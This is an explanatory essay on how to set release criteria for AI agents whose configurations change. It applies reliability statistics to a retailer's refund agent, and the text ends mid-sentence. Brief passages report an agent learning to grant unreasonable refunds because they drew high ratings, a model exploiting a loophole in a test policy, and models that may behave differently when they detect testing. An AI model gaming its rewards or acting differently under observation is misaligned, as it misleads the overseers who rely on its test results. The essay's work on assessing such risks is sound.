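# Criteria for deploying AI agents whose behaviour changes with updates, prompts and tasks

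## What changes in an AI agent and what a release decision claims

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a database search or a payment function, and uses the results to choose its next step. Companies use agents to write software, look up information and answer customers. A company normally tests an agent before releasing it and bases the release decision largely on the results.

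An AI agent tends to change after a company tests it. Model developers issue new versions, businesses that use the models rewrite the instructions they give them, and some agents keep notes on past work and act on them later. A deployment criterion is a rule for deciding which version of an agent may do which tasks. It specifies the evidence required and the threshold that evidence must meet. Engineers of safety-critical software, automated vehicles and medical devices faced versions of this problem before AI agents existed, and much of the relevant theory comes from them.

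### The agent as a configuration

An agent's behaviour depends on much besides its model, although people often refer to the agent by the model's name. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists several other components: the instructions that define the agent's role, the memory it can consult, the tools it acts through, and the controls that limit what it may see and change. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a similar list in formal notation, with the model as one of six items.

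An agent configuration is the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and surrounding software that together determine how an agent behaves at a given moment. Changing any of these creates a new configuration, even if the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) stay the same. Permissions are easy to overlook. Two customer-service agents may share a model, a prompt and a refund tool, but they have different configurations if only one needs a manager's approval for refunds above 50 dollars. A company that tests one of them learns little about the losses the other could cause.

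The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It controls what text the model sees at each step, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Gu (2026) argues in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* that the scores developers report for a model are really scores for the model plus a harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, cites an early demonstration in which an iterative loop around GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy on a set of short programming problems from 48.1% to 95.1%, above what the stronger GPT-4 managed without a loop. Those models are old and the problems were small, so the size of the effect probably does not carry over to current agents. Even so, a company that buys a well-tested model and builds its own harness has an agent that nobody has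 yet tested.

Liu also separates the harness from the environment, which is the files, websites, databases and services in which the agent acts. The environment is not part of the configuration, but it still affects the result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that the same agent can access different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone, and that the stakes differ too.

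### Where change comes from

The most visible change is a new model. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) surveys how developers alter a model after its initial training, from imitation of worked examples to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal is used to adjust its weights. A new model that is better overall can still behave differently in ways that matter to a particular business. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Claude Opus 4.7 was noticeably more verbose than its predecessor, and the company's engineers adjust the harness before each release because every model behaves a little differently.

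Deployers, the organisations that put an agent to work, also change it when they edit its prompt or tools. Anthropic was both developer and deployer of Claude Code, its programming agent, and the same post describes an instruction that its engineers added to curb verbosity by capping the length of the agent's messages. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss in performance, but in a broader set of tests run after release, performance fell by 3% on one test. The company withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it.

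An agent can also change without anyone editing it, by writing to its own memory or to a library of skills (stored procedures that it reuses). In a simulation in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a service agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and from then on associated refunds with high ratings.

Users bring new tasks. Suppose a furniture retailer starts selling concert tickets, and a concert is cancelled. The retailer's agent has the same configuration as the day before, but it now gets kinds of refund questions that its testers never asked.

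Lastly, outside services change. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical reimbursement agent that depends on an external service whose data format changes. For a user with little history, the agent hits an error and stops. But for a heavy user, it has a stored procedure built on the old format, so it may attempt a repair, send invalid data and carry outdated assumptions into later compliance checks. The example illustrates how a change in one part of a system can cause harm in another.

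Developers, deployers and the agent itself change the agent's configuration, so a sufficiently careful record of versions and memory contents would show those changes. New tasks and changed services affect the agent's inputs but not its configuration, so a company that re-tests only when its own version number goes up will miss them.

### Telling a change from noise

An agent's results vary between runs even when nothing has changed. Language models generate text by sampling from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several programming agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent's runs still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% with the temperature set to zero, which in theory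 removes the randomness. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding in parallel computation and how servers batch requests. A small early difference then leads the agent to take different steps.

This makes small differences in scores hard to interpret. Suppose single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a common figure in those results. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so two runs of the same agent would differ by 3 points or more roughly one time in six. If we instead compare averages of ten runs each, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.7 points, and a 3-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

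Sensitivity to the input is different from randomness. Suppose one customer writes "it never came" and another writes "tracking shows it as delivered but I don't have it", and the company's policy treats the two cases alike. If the agent always pays the first and always refuses the second, the inconsistency is a stable property of the configuration, and repeating the first message would never reveal it. IMDA therefore recommends that testers run the same test several times and also introduce small variations in the input. Sensitivity matters for release because the overall failure rate depends on the mix of messages that customers send, so the rate can change even if the agent does not.

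A tester can separate these effects by varying one thing at a time. Repeating the same input on the same configuration measures random variation, and rewording the input measures sensitivity to wording. To detect a change of configuration, the tester runs the same inputs several times on the old and new configurations and compares the results. If an agent writes a note to its memory after every task, its configuration changes slightly each time, so repeated runs test the same configuration only if the tester resets the memory between them, which doesn't happen in real use.

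In deployment, these kinds of change occur together. The prompt edit in Claude Code was one of three changes that Anthropic made over about six weeks, each affecting different users at different times. Anthropic reports that it at first had difficulty distinguishing complaints from the normal variation in user feedback, and that its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems.

### What "it passed its tests" leaves out

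*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) treats a test score as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer, any of which can vary. The statement "the agent passed its tests" specifies none of these and is much too vague to support a release.

A release decision has to specify the configuration, for the reasons above, and the tasks. Reliability engineers measure use in demands, where a demand is one occasion on which the agent has to act, such as a task or a conversation. The failure probability per demand is the chance that the agent fails, under a stated definition of failure, on a demand drawn from its real use. A failure rate measured on tasks chosen for a tester's convenience describes only those tasks, so the calculation has to include how often each kind of demand occurs in real use (the operational profile).

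"Failure" also needs a definition, and the right one is not obvious. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may tell a customer that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the booking exists in the database. The guide also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the policy. Anthropic thought this gave the user a better solution, but an airline might well disagree. More testing would not settle that dispute, because it is about what the agent was for.

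Severity is how much harm a failure does, including whether anyone can undo it. The guide's example test of a refund conversation checks, among other things, that the agent verifies the customer's identity, refunds no more than 100 dollars, shows empathy and finishes within ten turns. If a run must satisfy every check to pass, a single pass rate counts a polite, correct conversation that takes eleven turns the same as a payment to an impostor. IMDA instead considers the range of actions an agent can take and how reversible they are, which is closer to what a company needs to know when deciding on a release.

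Anthropic suggests that teams in early development begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. This is sensible advice for finding defects, but a test that small gives little confidence in a claim about rare ones. If the company can tolerate 1 failure in 1,000, an agent that fails on 1 task in 50 is twenty times over the limit, yet it has about a 36% chance of completing 50 independent test tasks without a failure.

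### A criterion for a refund agent

Consider a retailer with a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The agent handles 200 tasks a day, and the retailer updates it every week. The requirement is that it must wrongly pay out on fewer than 1 task in 1,000. A task here is one customer's case, from opening message to close, and counts as one demand. Written out as a deployment criterion, the requirement has these parts:

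| Part | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Configuration | This week's model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and harness |
| Tasks | Customer cases in the proportions in which they really arrive |
| Failure | The agent pays out money that the refund policy does not allow |
| Severity | Loss of the sum paid, which the retailer may not recover |
| Threshold | Failure probability per demand below 0.001 |
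| Confidence | A level that the retailer fixes before testing, such as 95% |
| Permission | What the agent may do if it meets the threshold, and for how long |

Let *p* be the probability that this configuration makes a wrongful payment on a demand drawn from its real use. The release decision claims that *p* < 0.001 and that the evidence supports this at the chosen level of confidence. The claim is about future customers, and the tests are evidence for it.

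The limit is 1 wrongful payment per 1,000 tasks of every kind, including questions about opening hours. If only a fifth of tasks are refund requests, the same limit allows a wrongful payment on 1 in 200 of those requests, which sounds much less strict. The definition of failure also leaves out wrongful refusals, so an agent that never paid anyone would satisfy the criterion. The retailer therefore needs a separate requirement for the service it owes its customers.

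At 200 tasks a day, the agent handles 1,400 between weekly updates and 73,000 in a year. An agent exactly at the limit would make a wrongful payment about once every five days, or 73 times a year. At 40 dollars each, those payments would total 2,920 dollars, less than a single wrongful payment of 5,000 dollars. A cap on refunds may therefore protect the retailer more than a modest improvement in the failure rate. A version exactly at the limit would average 1.4 wrongful payments before its replacement arrives, and a version twice as bad would average 2.8, so one week of use provides little evidence for telling them apart.

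### Permission to release, to expand and to continue

Permission to release is based on evidence gathered before real customers have used the configuration, so it depends heavily on how closely the tests resemble real use. A cautious retailer can limit the permission, for instance to a tenth of cases, with refunds capped at 50 dollars.

Permission to expand allows more users, new kinds of task or wider powers. Good results so far support it only partly. Raising the cap from 50 to 500 dollars, for example, changes the configuration. Each failure could cost ten times as much, and the higher cap may attract people who would not have bothered to deceive the agent for 50 dollars. IMDA suggests that organisations gradually widen who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach.

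Permission to continue is the easiest permission for organisations to grant without noticing, because leaving an agent running takes no action. But the evidence behind the original release becomes outdated as customers, services and the agent's memory change. A criterion for continuing has to specify in advance what would count against the agent and who can then stop it.

Lonkar builds a comparable separation into a proposed procedure for agents that generate their own updates. A candidate version must pass a statistical audit on fresh data and then run in a limited trial deployment before it replaces the current one. Lonkar acknowledges that the procedure has not been tested on a real agent. Lonkar also notes that, under any such scheme, restoring the earlier configuration does not reverse what the agent has already done in the outside world. For example, the retailer can reinstall last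 week's version within minutes, but doing so does not recover the refunds that this week's version paid out.

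## What a failure-free period can prove

The simplest deployment criterion for the refund agent is a trial period. The retailer runs the agent for two weeks, checks its payments, and expands its powers if it finds no wrongful ones. Reliability engineers use the term "failure-free period" for a stretch of time or a number of demands without an observed failure, and they have worked out fairly precisely how much such a period can prove. Two weeks is about long enough for a limit as modest as 1 failure in 1,000, provided the agent stays the same throughout.

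### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an agent fails each demand independently with the same probability *p*. It gets through one demand without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* demands with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 0.01, 300 demands would pass without a failure only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees 300 demands without a failure can therefore reject any *p* of 0.01 or higher at 95% confidence.

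In general, the tester rejects every *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* is below 0.05. The largest value left standing is the upper bound:

*p*_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

To bring the bound down to 0.001, the retailer needs 2,995 clean tasks, which take 15 days at 200 tasks a day. But it updates the agent every week, so each version handles only 1,400 tasks. After a clean week, the bound is about 0.0021, twice the limit, and the retailer can be about 75% confident that *p* is below 0.001.

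Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that a classical statement of "95% confidence" means software worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that this particular agent is good enough.

The test can also reject a good agent. An agent with a failure probability of 0.0005, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A retailer that adopts this criterion needs an agent that fails far less often than the limit allows, or it will spend much of its time investigating unlucky runs.

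### Counting demands instead of days

The formula uses the number of demands (here, tasks), not the length of the period. Two weeks without an incident means 2,800 tasks for the refund agent, which gives an upper bound of roughly 0.1% on its failure rate. For an agent that prepares one report a day, it means 14 tasks and a bound of roughly 19%. For one that handles 100,000 conversations a day, it means 1.4 million tasks and a bound of roughly 0.0002%.

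In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli convert operating time *t* into a number of inputs *n* using *n* = *Kt*, where *K* is the number of inputs per unit of time. They fix the requirement at a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during ten hours and assume that each test takes a tenth of a second. The expected test time is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.32 years for one that receives one input a day, because the slower system has far fewer chances to fail in ten hours. They warn that this shorter test time is little help for real-time systems, whose designers cannot choose a slower input rate.

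Testing is usually easier to speed up for an agent that answers messages than for an aircraft. The retailer could run 3,000 test conversations in parallel overnight, and would need the 15 days only if it insisted on live customers. If it used test conversations, it would have to show that they are like the real ones and that its method of marking the answers is accurate.

Even a count of tasks can mislead if few of them give the agent an opportunity to fail. If a fifth of the retailer's tasks are usually refund requests, 3,000 tasks include 600. In a quiet month when only one task in twenty is a refund request, they include 150, and the bound on the failure rate per refund request is about 2%. Once the usual mix returns, a 2% failure rate on refund requests would mean failures in 0.4% of all tasks, four times the limit.

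### When the limit is very low

Much of the classic literature concerns limits far stricter than the retailer's. A much-quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer can conclude when a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability distribution over the possible failure rates (the prior) and revises it in the light of the evidence. For an observer who starts from a form of complete ignorance, they found:

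P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion already observed. A stronger prior helps, but in the worked example, an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours after testing for only a thousand essentially has to believe it before testing starts.

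If we count tasks instead of hours, a refund agent that has completed 3,000 tasks without a failure has an even chance of making a wrongful payment within the next 3,000. This sounds much worse than "95% confidence that *p* is below 0.001", but both follow from the same calculation. Many failure rates below 0.001, such as 0.0005, would still produce a failure or two in 3,000 tasks.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion using classical methods. A system with one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it first failed would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

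*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously from 2009 to 2015. The 275 million miles is a minimum, since it assumes no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same 100 cars.

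Derek Jones, a software engineer, objected on a safety mailing list that the 400 years depend on an arbitrary choice of 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply on the same list, that a fleet of that size exists only after someone has allowed mass operation, and Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what could justify allowing it.

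If the retailer could tolerate a failure by its agent, such as publishing customers' card details, only once in a million tasks, it would need 3 million tasks without that failure, which would take 41 years at its present rate. A company with millions of conversations a day could collect that evidence in a day or two, but its customers would bear the risk in the meantime.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever proposed a fixed numerical limit to what testing can show. The limit depends on the claim, the confidence required, and how much testing is practical. They add that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle (whatever decides if an output is correct) had become more important. By that standard, testing could easily show that an agent meets a refund limit of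 1 in 1,000, but the retailer's agent doesn't stay the same for long enough.

### After a failure

If the agent makes a wrongful payment on its 2,000th task, the retailer can either extend the test without changing the configuration or repair the agent and restart the test.

If the retailer extends the test after a failure, it has to count that failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.001 takes about 4,740 tasks if one failure is allowed and about 6,300 if two are. The retailer should decide how many failures to allow before testing starts. If it plans for 3,000 tasks without a failure and extends the test to 4,740 only after seeing one, an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 0.001 gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

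A looser rule is to reset the counter after every failure and stop at the first clean run of 3,000 tasks. Almost any agent would eventually pass if it stayed unchanged, so the result depends mainly on how long the retailer is willing to keep testing. An agent exactly at the limit would need about 19,000 tasks on average, or 95 days, and one that fails twice as often would need about 200,000 tasks.

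Repairing the agent creates a new configuration. Salako and Zhao (2022) report in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that engineers in the nuclear industry typically take a reactor protection system offline after a failure, fix it, and resume testing with a fresh sequence of demands. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the fresh sequence is necessary because a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the harm it may do. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

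Starting again from zero after a failure discards the failure as well as the clean tasks before it, even though the failure is evidence about the agent and the people who build it. The general form of Littlewood and Strigini's formula takes the failure into account. With one failure on the record, and no credit for the repair, the chance of completing another period of equal length without a failure falls from one half to one quarter. To bring the chance back to one half, the record has to be about 2.4 times as long as the period ahead. This calculation underestimates the chance after a good repair and overestimates it after one that makes things worse, but it shows that the original test length is not necessarily cautious.

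Repeated repair also gives diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

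### What a defensible prior saves

The zero-failure bound does not use anything the retailer knew before the test, which can be a serious omission. Suppose that, of 100 candidate versions of the agent, 90 have a failure rate just over the limit of 0.001 and 10 have a rate of 0.0001. After 3,000 tasks each, about 4.5 of the bad versions and 7.4 of the good ones would have no failures. More than a third of the versions that passed this "95%" test would therefore be bad.

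A full Bayesian calculation would account for this, but it requires a probability for every possible value of *p*, and hardly anyone can justify such a detailed prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior compatible with those beliefs that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

In the basic version that Salako and Zhao review, the assessor states a single belief: with probability *θ*, the failure probability is no higher than some ambitious target *ε*, which is well below the required bound *b*. The worst prior compatible with this belief puts probability *θ* exactly at *ε* and the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *b*. An agent just above *b* is unacceptable, but it is also the unacceptable agent most likely to produce a clean record. After *n* clean demands, the lowest justified confidence that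 *p* is within the bound is:

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

For the refund agent, let *b* be 0.001 and *ε* be 0.0001. The formula then gives these values:

| Prior confidence that *p* ≤ 0.0001 | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence | Days at 200 tasks a day | Confidence after one clean week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 29 | 28% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 16 | 78% |
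| 75% | 2,050 | 10 | 91% |
| 90% | 830 | 4 | 97% |

A retailer that can defend a prior of 90% needs 830 clean tasks instead of 2,995 and can finish before the next weekly update, while one that starts at 10% needs nearly a month. Strong prior evidence can therefore shorten testing considerably, so an assessor under pressure to release has an incentive to exaggerate that evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software developers could usually justify strong priors. They considered a developer whose method had succeeded in *n* projects out of *n*. If the projects are independent and the observer starts out knowing nothing about the method's success rate, the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes in eight attempts, and someone must have established that each product met its requirement. They thought even this was optimistic,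 because a new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. The retailer will be tempted to count its earlier weekly versions as successes, but evidence from an old version may not apply to a new one.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the most conservative prior depends on the claim. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in an upper bound on *p* differs from the one that gives the lowest chance of completing the next thousand demands without a failure. If the retailer changes its claim from "fewer than 1 in 1,000" to "no wrongful payment next week", it has to redo the calculation.

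### When failures come in clusters

All these results assume that demands are independent, but software failures often cluster. Salako and Zhao collect several reasons from earlier work: troublesome inputs arrive together, a failure corrupts the program's internal state, or conditions become more difficult for a while. All three could affect the refund agent. A courier's outage may send it a hundred similar complaints in an afternoon, an unreasonable refund stored in its memory may lead it to grant more, and customers may share a phrase that gets it to approve refunds it shouldn't.

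To represent clustering, Salako and Zhao use a model with one extra quantity, *λ*, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If *λ* equals the overall failure probability *p*, the demands are independent. If *λ* is higher than *p*, failures cluster, and so do successes. In the extreme case where *λ* is 1, every demand has the same result as the first, so the probability of a clean record is 1 − *p*, however long the test. An agent with a failure probability of 1% would then have a 99% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, or 300,000.

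An assessor can allow for the possibility that failures cluster without being sure that they do. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, Salako and Zhao gave three hypothetical assessors different priors about the failure probability and the same 5% belief that successive results were positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulated, each assessor's conservative confidence at first stayed close to the standard figure, then grew more slowly, peaked and declined towards zero. A 5% belief in negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, had no visible effect.

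This can happen with the refund agent. If the assessor keeps the 90% prior from the table and gives half of the remaining 10% to the possibility that the agent is just over the limit and *λ* is 1, the lowest justified confidence peaks at just under 93% after about 2,200 clean tasks, so the retailer never reaches 95%. It then falls to 87% after 10,000 tasks and 71% after 20,000, because even a good agent, with a failure probability of 0.0001, should fail about twice in 20,000 tasks. When it doesn't, the assessor has to take seriously the possibility that the test could not have revealed a failure. Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary causes: the test cases may be unrepresentatively easy, or the oracle may miss failures.

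Confidence behaves differently if the assessor believes beforehand that the software might contain no faults at all. A long failure-free record is then what the assessor expects, so confidence rises to a ceiling and stays there. With the figures above, the ceiling would be about 94.7%. Salako and Zhao consider this belief reasonable for a simple reactor protection system but not for the machine-learning software in a self-driving car. It is no more plausible for an agent built on a language model.

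In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao found that a few failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than a failure-free record would. In their self-driving example, isolated failures among a very large number of failure-free miles showed that the test could detect failures and that one failure did not lead to a long series of them. Each extra failure also required much more driving, so this is no reason to welcome failures. A retailer could get some of the same reassurance by planting known wrongful payments among the cases its auditors review and counting how many they catch.

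These are worst-case results, and a *λ* of exactly 1 is an extreme assumption. Weaker clustering raises the bound less. If the refund agent's tasks came in groups of ten with identical outcomes, 3,000 tasks would amount to 300 independent trials, and the bound would be 1% instead of 0.1%. The more important limitation is that the model keeps *p* and *λ* constant. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that it cannot represent software updates that add or remove faults.

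### From a clean record to a release

The argument for releasing an agent after 3,000 clean tasks needs five premises:

1. The demands were independent of one another.
2. The configuration stayed the same during the period and will stay the same afterwards.
3. The demands resembled those the agent will meet after release.
4. Someone would have noticed a failure if one had occurred.
5. The agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

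If all five hold, we can conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.001. An adaptive agent makes each one harder to justify, some much more than others.

The biggest problem with the retailer's plan is that the agent's configuration keeps changing. Suppose the agent completes 73,000 tasks in a year without a wrongful payment. The upper bound on its average failure probability over the year is then about 0.004%. But 52 versions shared those tasks, and the bound for any one of them, judged on its own record, is still 0.21%. The 53rd version has no record. If its prompt contains a mistake that raises the failure probability to 1%, it will make about 14 wrongful payments in its first week, even though there were none in the previous year.

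If the agent writes to its memory after every task, the strict position is even worse, because each configuration handles only one demand. Most notes presumably change very little, so treating every one as a new agent would be absurd. But the zero-failure bound has no term for how much a configuration has changed, so judging a change harmless requires other evidence. Butler and Finelli add that if the failure probability varies over time, the tester has to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing.

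Test conditions stop matching conditions in use more gradually. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that they knew of no way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. The quiet month described earlier weakened the retailer's bound by a factor of four, even though the agent had not changed. Likewise, a failure-free period with refunds capped at 50 dollars gives little evidence of how reliable the agent will be after the retailer raises the cap.

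The premise that a retailer would most easily overlook is probably that every failure gets noticed. A customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain. If the retailer notices only a fraction *d* of wrongful payments, a clean record bounds *d* × *p*, and the bound on *p* itself is 3/(*dn*). After 3,000 tasks with no noticed failure, the bound is 0.2% if the retailer notices half of the failures, and 1%, ten times the limit, if it notices a tenth. The retailer can solve this by auditing randomly chosen cases, but then only the audited cases count. If it audits one case in ten, it needs 150 days to accumulate 3,000 of them.

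The remaining premise, that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, is harder to quantify. Some models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. If the refund agent did so, no number of clean tests would bound how often it fails in ordinary use. A trial with real customers reduces this worry, unless the agent can tell that it is in a trial.

The effects of violating different premises multiply. If the retailer notices half of all wrongful payments and tasks come in groups of ten, 3,000 clean tasks support a bound of about 2%. That is twenty times the limit, even with no update to the agent.

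### The case for a fixed period

Requiring a failure-free period is still useful because a shop manager, an engineer and an insurer can all understand the rule, and it is good at catching frequent failures. A version that fails on 1% of tasks has less than one chance in a million of completing a week of 1,400 independent tasks without a failure. At 0.5%, the chance is still only about 1 in 1,100. The test is weaker for failure rates closer to the retailer's limit. A version that fails twice as often as the retailer allows has about a 6% chance of a week without failures. For an agent that changes every week, detecting a badly broken version quickly may be more useful than estimating a good version's failure rate precisely.

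Kalra and Paddock likewise calculate that a few million failure-free miles would be enough to show that injury and crash rates are acceptable. Deaths are much rarer, so no feasible amount of test driving could establish the death rate.

The calculation is also useful for rejecting claims. Strigini concedes that the assumption of an unchanging system in unchanging conditions is "normally wrong", but he defends checking whether a claim would hold under it, because the result shows how overoptimistic the claim is. Suppose a vendor says that its agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, and its only evidence is 2,000 tasks without a failure. Even under that assumption, the evidence supports a bound of only 1 in 670. The claim can therefore be rejected as unsupported without examining the vendor's prompts or model.

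A fixed period is fairly hard to manipulate afterwards if the retailer writes down the configuration, the definition of failure, the method of checking and the starting date before it begins. The starting date matters because an agent exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of completing a particular run of 3,000 tasks without a failure, but about a 98.5% chance of having a failure-free run of that length somewhere in a year's records.

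## Whether evidence from an old version counts for a new one

The refund agent must complete about 3,000 tasks without a wrong payout to show that it makes such payouts on fewer than 1 task in 1,000, but the retailer replaces each version after 1,400 tasks. No version will ever qualify if every update resets the count to zero. If the count carries over in full, the agent qualifies in its third week and stays qualified even if that week's update adds a serious mistake to the prompt.

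Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, point out that a small change can radically reduce a system's reliability but rarely does. The old version's record is therefore still evidence about the new one, but weaker evidence. There is now a method for calculating how much weaker, but it requires the assessor to state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and that confidence is hard to justify for an AI agent.

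### Proven in use

Safety engineers call an argument from past service "proven in use". For example, a plant operator may want to build a safety system around a sensor that has worked well for years, although nobody has assessed it against current standards. IEC 61508, a family of standards for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), allows this under demanding conditions. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence, which includes recorded hours in use, records of firmware revisions, evidence that the new application is clearly comparable, and a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones.

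The conditions for software are stricter still. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) limits such claims to the two lowest of four safety levels. The user has to document the combinations of inputs, execution sequences and timings in the new use, and show that they occurred with the same relative frequency in the old one. The hardware and the demand profile have to be identical. An agent's memory is a hidden internal state, and according to a note in the standard, such states can affect how software runs even when these conditions are met.

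ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, also allows proven-in-use arguments. The worked example in ISO (2012) defines the candidate component, analyses what has changed, and sets target values. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, says the standard gives little justification for its numbers.

The refund agent would fail these tests almost every week, because its prompt changes, its memory grows, and a cancelled concert can change the mix of requests. The record-keeping rules are still worth copying, especially the separation of dangerous failures from safe ones. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a driving monitor whose log records failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms. They found that even an assessor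 who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A retailer has the same problem if its old logs record only "decision overturned", without distinguishing wrongful payments from wrongful refusals.

### The no-worse-than claim

Regulators often accept something weaker than an identical system. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as the one before it, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, turned this idea into a probability. Let *p*_A be the failure probability per demand of the old system and *p*_B that of the new one. The assessor's confidence in the no-worse-than claim is:

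φ = P(*p*_B ≤ *p*_A)

Even a high φ gives little assurance by itself. Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails on exactly 1 demand in 1,000 and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse (φ = 0.9). In the worst case consistent with those beliefs, the new system has a 90% chance of being just as good as the old one and a 10% chance of failing every time. Its expected failure probability is then about 0.10, a hundred times that of the old system. If the assessor is only 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, the new system's expected failure probability rises to about 0.11.

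Testing the new system soon rules out the absurd part of this. The worst-case expected failure probability is about 0.005 after 10 clean demands, 0.00104 after 1,000 and 0.001 after 10,000. More testing cannot bring it below 0.001, because the assessor has stated no belief about how far below 0.001 either system might be. Littlewood and colleagues found that this limit disappears if the assessor has some confidence that the old system contains no faults, but nobody could defend that belief for the refund agent.

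They also warn against using the full probability distribution for the old system's failure rate as the starting point for the new system, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This is optimistic, though it looks cautious, because an improvement can turn a system so bad that testing would expose it into one that is only moderately bad and passes the tests. In one of their examples, the old system's failure probability averages about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case expected failure probability is 0.000026, whereas reusing the old distribution would give about 0.000009.

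### Adding the old record

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied the no-worse-than claim to changed conditions. In their example, a self-driving car has completed a number of driving scenarios in a city in winter without a failure, and the assessor wants to know how safe it will be in the same city in summer. Here *p*_A is the failure probability per scenario in winter and *p*_B the one in summer. The assessor states three beliefs:

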